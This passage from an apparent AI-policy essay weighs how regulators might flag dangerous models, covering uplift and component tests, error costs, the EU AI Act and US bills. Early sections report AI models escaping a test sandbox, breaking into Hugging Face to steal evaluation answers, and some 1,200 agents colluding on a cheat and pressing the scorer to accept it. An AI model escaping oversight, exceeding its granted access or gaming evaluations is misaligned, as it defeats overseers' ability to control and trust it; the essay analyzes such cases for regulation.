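The uplift ratio compares people who have an AI with people who don't, so it cannot be calculated for an AI that acts by itself. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover this case in their clauses on conduct without human oversight and on evading control. Testers have to measure performance instead, by giving the AI a goal and observing how far it gets.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a case of this kind. Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026) that two OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do. The test gave them no direct internet access, but they obtained it and took the test's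 solutions from Hugging Face's systems.

People had set the models the goal of solving the test, but nobody had asked for a break-in. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person, and here there was no person to help. A performance test was the right kind, though the models' conduct was better evidence of their hacking ability than the score they were trying to inflate. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached real organizations during evaluations.

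Some legal definitions cover the incident better than others. In California, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly committee notes that amendments limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. A break-in that injures nobody would have to qualify some other way, perhaps as deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone, which makes it much better suited to early warning.

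Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not cover the July break-in. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns of powerful AI systems, but it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the models left the test when they left its environment, but a shutdown power shouldn't depend on winning that argument.

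### Access gained along the way

A rule that counts access as a component works only if the AI's access stays as the inspector found it. The July incident shows that access can change without anyone changing the system. The co-location rule from the earlier example applies only when hazardous knowledge, software and internet access are present together. At the start of the test, an inspector would have correctly recorded no internet access and concluded that the rule did not apply, but that conclusion would have been wrong within days.

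Whether an AI can acquire access depends on its skill, so finding out requires a performance test. This removes much of the advantage of counting components, which was that nobody had to observe the dangerous behavior. Isolation still had some effect, since the models used a substantial amount of computing to get out, according to OpenAI, and a weaker model might have failed. A sensible rule would treat isolation as a safeguard whose strength the developer must demonstrate against the model in question, rather than as a missing component.

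Developers may also deliberately let an AI used inside the company edit experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which customers' versions cannot do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, warn that assessments at a single point in time miss changes in internal systems, which evolve continuously. California requires summaries of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but Kwon and Casper find no definition of which changes require an update between reports.

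The FRONTIER Act's rule on substantial modifications doesn't clearly solve this. It applies to changes in how a developer deploys a model, and the bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. A company could connect an internal model to its most sensitive systems without deploying it in that sense. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan notes that large developers would still have to report catastrophic risk from internal use, so the change would not be entirely hidden, but it might not prompt a new assessment when it happened.

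### Tests that stay isolated

Isolated tests have a related weakness in that their results are reliable only if the isolation holds. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, into the July incident. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or sealed test environments, were in contact with one another. Within four hours, they developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

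Contact of this kind spoils the statistics as well as the score. If *m* agents influence one another so that their results have a correlation of ρ, they provide only as much information as

*m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent attempts. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10 attempts. A regulator who saw 1,200 results would be far too confident in the average.

Isolation can also hide failures that appear only in longer or more ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. Those tests will help with the failures OpenAI knows about, but they came after staff had given the model real work.

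Testers can't just remove the walls, because a more realistic test of an AI that hacks is also more likely to harm somebody. They could instead build barriers inside a larger sealed environment, put simulated companies beyond them, and record every form of access the AI gains as part of its result. The outer wall would still have to hold against the model, and testers would have to establish that it could before they knew how capable the model was.

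## What each error costs and how the tests can be combined

Every test examined so far would flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Lawmakers can move a threshold to reduce one error at the expense of increasing the other, or combine tests so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. To choose well, they need some idea of how much harm each error does.

### Who pays for a mistake

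False positives first cost developers money. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" because developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk still have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports. Customers also lose out if a review delays a useful product. Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasize a less obvious problem. Few officials have the expertise to judge advanced AI, and reviewing harmless models leaves them less time for worrying ones. Enough false positives can therefore lead officials to overlook dangers among the models they already regulate.

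Nobody has a good estimate of these costs. CCIA, a technology trade group, calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and because it covers state AI laws in general, it is a poor guide to the cost of regulating a few dozen of the largest models.

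The public bears the harm from most false negatives. An epidemic could be thousands of times worse than the smallest catastrophe that American statutes cover. Most dangerous models will probably never cause a catastrophe, so the expected harm from missing one is an average over many cases with no harm and a few with severe harm. False negatives are also harder to undo than false positives. A regulator who wrongly covers a model can lift the duties later, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

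Wrongly clearing a model and wrongly flagging one harm different people, so whoever runs the test has a reason to lean one way. A developer testing its own model would rather clear it, and an official who expects the blame for a disaster would rather flag it. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would make private evaluators more cautious. The bill lists no penalty for being too strict, but an evaluator would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

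Evaluators also face pressure in the other direction, because developers hire them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, predicts that auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble under Illinois's audit law, which leaves companies to choose and pay their own auditors. The threat of losing a license should offset some of this pressure, though it is hard to say how much.

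### When a flag is worth acting on

Suppose a regulator believes that a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Acting against a harmless model costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Failing to act against a dangerous one costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Both figures measure how much worse the mistake is than the right decision would have been. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP and not acting costs *p* × C_FN, so the regulator should act when

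*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors do equal harm, the regulator should act when the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If missing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as acting against a safe one, a 1 percent chance of danger is enough.

The threshold depends on what the regulator proposes to do. Suppose a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe, an average loss of $2 billion, and stronger safeguards would halve that loss at a cost of $10 million. Requiring them for a harmless model wastes $10 million. Omitting them from a dangerous model saves $10 million but forgoes $1 billion of protection, a net loss of $990 million. The threshold for requiring safeguards is therefore a probability of 10 ÷ (10 + 990), or 1 percent, that the model is dangerous.

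Blocking the model would remove the whole $2 billion risk, but suppose it would also cost $1 billion in lost benefits. Blocking a harmless model then wastes $1 billion, and failing to block a dangerous one loses a net $1 billion, so the threshold for blocking is a 50 percent chance that the model is dangerous. A regulator could therefore reasonably require safeguards for a model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous but not block it.

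This rule counts only average costs, but people may be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues say someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk.

Other industries have such limits. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI regulators have much less experience to draw on when estimating such probabilities. The $100 billion and 2 percent in the example are invented, and changing either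 by a factor of ten could reverse the decision.

### Two hundred models

The best combination of tests also depends on the two errors. In a hypothetical case, a regulator oversees 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A component test with 95 percent sensitivity and 60 percent specificity would flag, on average, 9.5 of the dangerous models and 76 of the 190 harmless ones. An uplift test with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would flag, on average, 8 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones.

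If the rule requires both tests to be positive, it catches 0.95 × 0.80 × 10 = 7.6 dangerous models and flags 0.40 × 0.05 × 190 = 3.8 harmless ones. If either positive result is enough, both tests miss a dangerous model 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent, of the time, so the rule catches 9.9. Both tests clear a harmless model 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 percent, of the time, so the rule flags the other 43 percent, or 81.7.

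The last two columns of the table add up the cost of the errors, using the invented costs for safeguards and for blocking.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Cost of errors if a flag means safeguards | Cost of errors if a flag means blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Component test** | 9.5 | 76 | 11% | $1.3 billion | $76.5 billion |
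| **Uplift test** | 8 | 9.5 | 46% | $2.1 billion | $11.5 billion |
| **Both required** | 7.6 | 3.8 | 67% | $2.4 billion | $6.2 billion |
| **Either sufficient** | 9.9 | 81.7 | 11% | $0.9 billion | $81.8 billion |

For safeguards, accepting either result is cheapest, because a few dozen unnecessary sets of safeguards cost less than one missed danger. For blocking, requiring both is cheapest, and it is the only one of the four rules that would cost less than blocking nothing, at $10 billion.

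A regulator could require safeguards for every model that the component test flags, and consider blocking only those that the uplift test also flags. Flagged models that the uplift test clears would still need safeguards. Of the 85.5 models that the component test flags, the uplift test clears 74.1, and 1.9 of those are dangerous. Each cleared model therefore has a 2.6 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1 percent threshold for safeguards.

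### When the tests fail together

These figures assume that the tests make mistakes independently. Among dangerous models, a miss by one test must not change the chance that the other test misses the same model, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless models.

In practice, both tests could easily flag the same harmless model. A large model full of textbook biology might meet the component test and also improve volunteers' scores in a trial that ends with a written plan, even if none of the plans would work in a laboratory. In the worst case, the component test flags every harmless model that the uplift test flags. Requiring both would then leave 9.5 false positives instead of 3.8. At most 8 of the 17.5 flagged models, or 46 percent, would be dangerous, and blocking them would no longer be worthwhile.

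Shared misses are a bigger problem for the rule that accepts either result. A small distilled model might stay below the compute threshold and also show little uplift in a trial because its interface confused the volunteers. If the uplift test misses every dangerous model that the component test misses, the rule misses an average of 0.5 dangerous models instead of 0.1.

The tests' errors could also overlap less than they would if they were independent, and combining the tests would then work better than the table suggests. Regulators should therefore look for a second test that fails for different reasons from the first. A hands-on laboratory trial would probably complement a knowledge test better than another written exam would, although it costs far more.

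The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one of the 200 were dangerous, a model that both tests flagged would have a 16 percent chance of being dangerous, rather than 67 percent. The regulator would need stronger evidence before blocking it, even though the tests were just as accurate.

### A filter first, then a test

Many defenders of compute thresholds don't think operation counts should determine which models are dangerous. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny and early precautions. Capability tests would then determine whether a developer has to add safeguards before going further.

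The main benefit is that regulators need fewer expensive trials. In the 200-model example, filtering with the component test first reduces uplift trials from 200 to about 86 and raises the share of dangerous models among those tested from 5 percent to 11 percent.

A dangerous model that the component test misses never reaches the uplift test. If distillation lowered the component test's sensitivity to 60 percent, the two-stage process would find only 4.8 of the 10 dangerous models, and even a perfect uplift test would raise that only to 6. The component threshold should therefore be low enough to include many harmless models, since the uplift test can clear them. A high threshold makes more sense when covered models face heavy duties straight away.

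Some American bills have filters that would work badly in this role. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly launched system has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill, read literally, would exclude it during its first months on the market, when people know least about what it can do.

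Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if nobody finishes the second test. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, the National Security Agency would review covered models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could deploy the model if the government missed the deadline. That protects companies from endless delay, but it would also let them deploy unexamined models if the agency had too few staff to review them in time.

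### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has the most complete version of this design already in law. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also put a model in the class, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

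The Act uses compute as evidence of capability, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider, usually the developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will, which may happen before training starts. The provider may then argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the duties apply.

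Maldonado describes the rebuttal as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That should usually be enough, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. But the comparison is with other AI models, so a model that greatly helps novices could have a good case for exemption once better models overtook it.

Below 10²⁵ operations, the burden of proof moves to the Commission, which must justify a designation using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Three concern what goes into building the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the compute used in training. A fourth covers the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences. The fifth, a broad one on performance, covers benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and the tools the model can use. The last two are the numbers of business users and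 end users.

This lets the Commission correct a false negative without changing the threshold for everyone. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after its model is designated, but must give new and objective reasons. The Commission can't designate every dangerous model, because the scheme covers only general-purpose ones. A narrow drug-design tool such as MegaSyn would probably fall outside it.

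The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. In the 200-model example, the component test sends 85.5 models to an uplift trial. If half of those trials are inconclusive and the rest are as accurate as before, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove the case.

| Who has to prove the case | Dangerous models regulated | Harmless models regulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer must show that the model is safe** | 8.6 | 39.9 |
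| **Regulator must show that the model is dangerous** | 3.8 | 1.9 |

Placing the burden of proof on developers more than doubles the number of dangerous models under regulation and multiplies the number of harmless ones by 21. The European choice is easier to defend for duties such as testing and security than it would be for a ban. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But a successful rebuttal removes all these duties at once. In the example, models that passed the uplift test were still likely enough to be dangerous that safeguards were justified.

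The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, concentrates on four risks that providers should examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists three main sources of these risks.

- Capabilities are what the model can do, such as finding security flaws, planning over long periods or automating AI research.
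- Propensities are what the model tends to do, such as deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other AI systems.
- Affordances are what its circumstances allow, including its access to tools and sensitive data, the amount of human oversight, and how the developer releases it.

Many of the things a component test would count are affordances under the Code, including the attack harness that transformed the fifteenth-ranked model in Booz Allen's test. Under the Code, the provider weighs such tools and forms of access, but their presence or absence doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. Neither a component test nor an uplift test measures propensities, which mattered as much as skill when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

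### Thresholds that only go up

The Commission can also raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending, but would have no power to lower them. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, also describes only a power to increase the thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to this limit.

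The restriction conflicts with the bill's criterion for setting thresholds. The Under Secretary is supposed to set them so that they include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Meeting that criterion requires correcting both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but raising a threshold can correct only over-inclusion.

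If officials found that distilled models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations gave novices a great deal of help, the Under Secretary could not extend coverage to them. The Secretary's emergency power would not help, because it applies only to frontier models, which the bill defines as those above 10²⁶ operations. Congress would have to change the law. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds every two years, but only to decide whether they should be raised.

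There is a case for letting an agency raise the threshold, since cheaper chips will bring more harmless models under the law. If the agency can only raise it, small developers also know that the law won't be extended to them without a vote in Congress. But such an agency will tend to reduce coverage even when the evidence is mixed. Congress could instead let the agency also lower the threshold after public notice, a waiting period and a written finding of danger.

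New York's RAISE Act originally addressed part of this problem by covering distilled models. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording. The change made the state laws more uniform, but it also made small, capable models more likely to fall outside them.

The revised FRONTIER Act may leave the limit in place, though its full text was still unpublished in late November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would leave stronger state laws in force, require more reporting of safety incidents, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. None of these changes would let the regulator lower a threshold. But keeping stronger state laws could reduce the damage, because a state might then be free to cover models above 10²⁵ operations.

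### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending, rather than either kind of test, to decide who is covered. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

One of their reasons is that operations are becoming harder to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include compute used for generating training data, repeating a failed run, or trying a technique that made no difference. If models keep learning after release, lawmakers would also have to decide when training ends. Two states could answer differently and so disagree about whether the same model was covered. A company's spending is easier to follow and usually changes more slowly than its technology.

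Another objection to capability triggers is that they give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since new duties apply only if they find one. This objection is strong against a law that relies on voluntary testing, but much weaker against a two-stage rule, which would require every developer above the compute threshold to run the test.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological threats and a weaker model that has such knowledge. An inspector could clear each model separately and overlook what they could do together. A regulator that supervised the whole company would be more likely to notice the danger.

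Covered companies might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find, and how they tested for them. They would also report major decisions between reports. Regulators then wouldn't have to decide when an updated product counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

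A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, fairly convincingly, that banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

They say they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models behind the frontier, and suggest a large investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Their sample definition counts only research meant to produce models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it would not cover a company that spent $2 billion on biological design tools alone. They acknowledge that their proposal does not address narrow AI systems.

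Covering a company by mistake would do little harm, because reporting and inspection are cheap for a company that spends $1 billion a year. Blocking one of its models would need separate evidence.

Anthropic's proposals use different criteria to decide which developers to regulate and when to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's June framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. Under the draft bill that followed, the government could ask a court to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophic harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The division is sensible in principle, but a court that waited until the danger was near might act too late.

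### The June 2026 export controls

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw its best models, apparently without using either kind of test. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to new models. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model.

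Bullock explains that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that the action affected Anthropic's two most advanced models and that both returned on July 1.

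Bullock attributes the decision to officials' concern about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos models and to a vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. He mentions no operation count, test score or level of uplift that Fable 5 had exceeded, so a developer planning its next model could not learn from the June action what to avoid. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s used a poor measure, but an exporter could at least look up the limit.

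The missing criterion also makes the decision hard to judge afterwards. Withdrawing the models for 19 days may have been justified if the vulnerability was serious, but if it was minor, the government deprived Anthropic's customers of a useful product for little benefit. Bullock doesn't say which he believes. He objects that officials were apparently caught by surprise and relied on powers not designed for AI, with no due process for the company.
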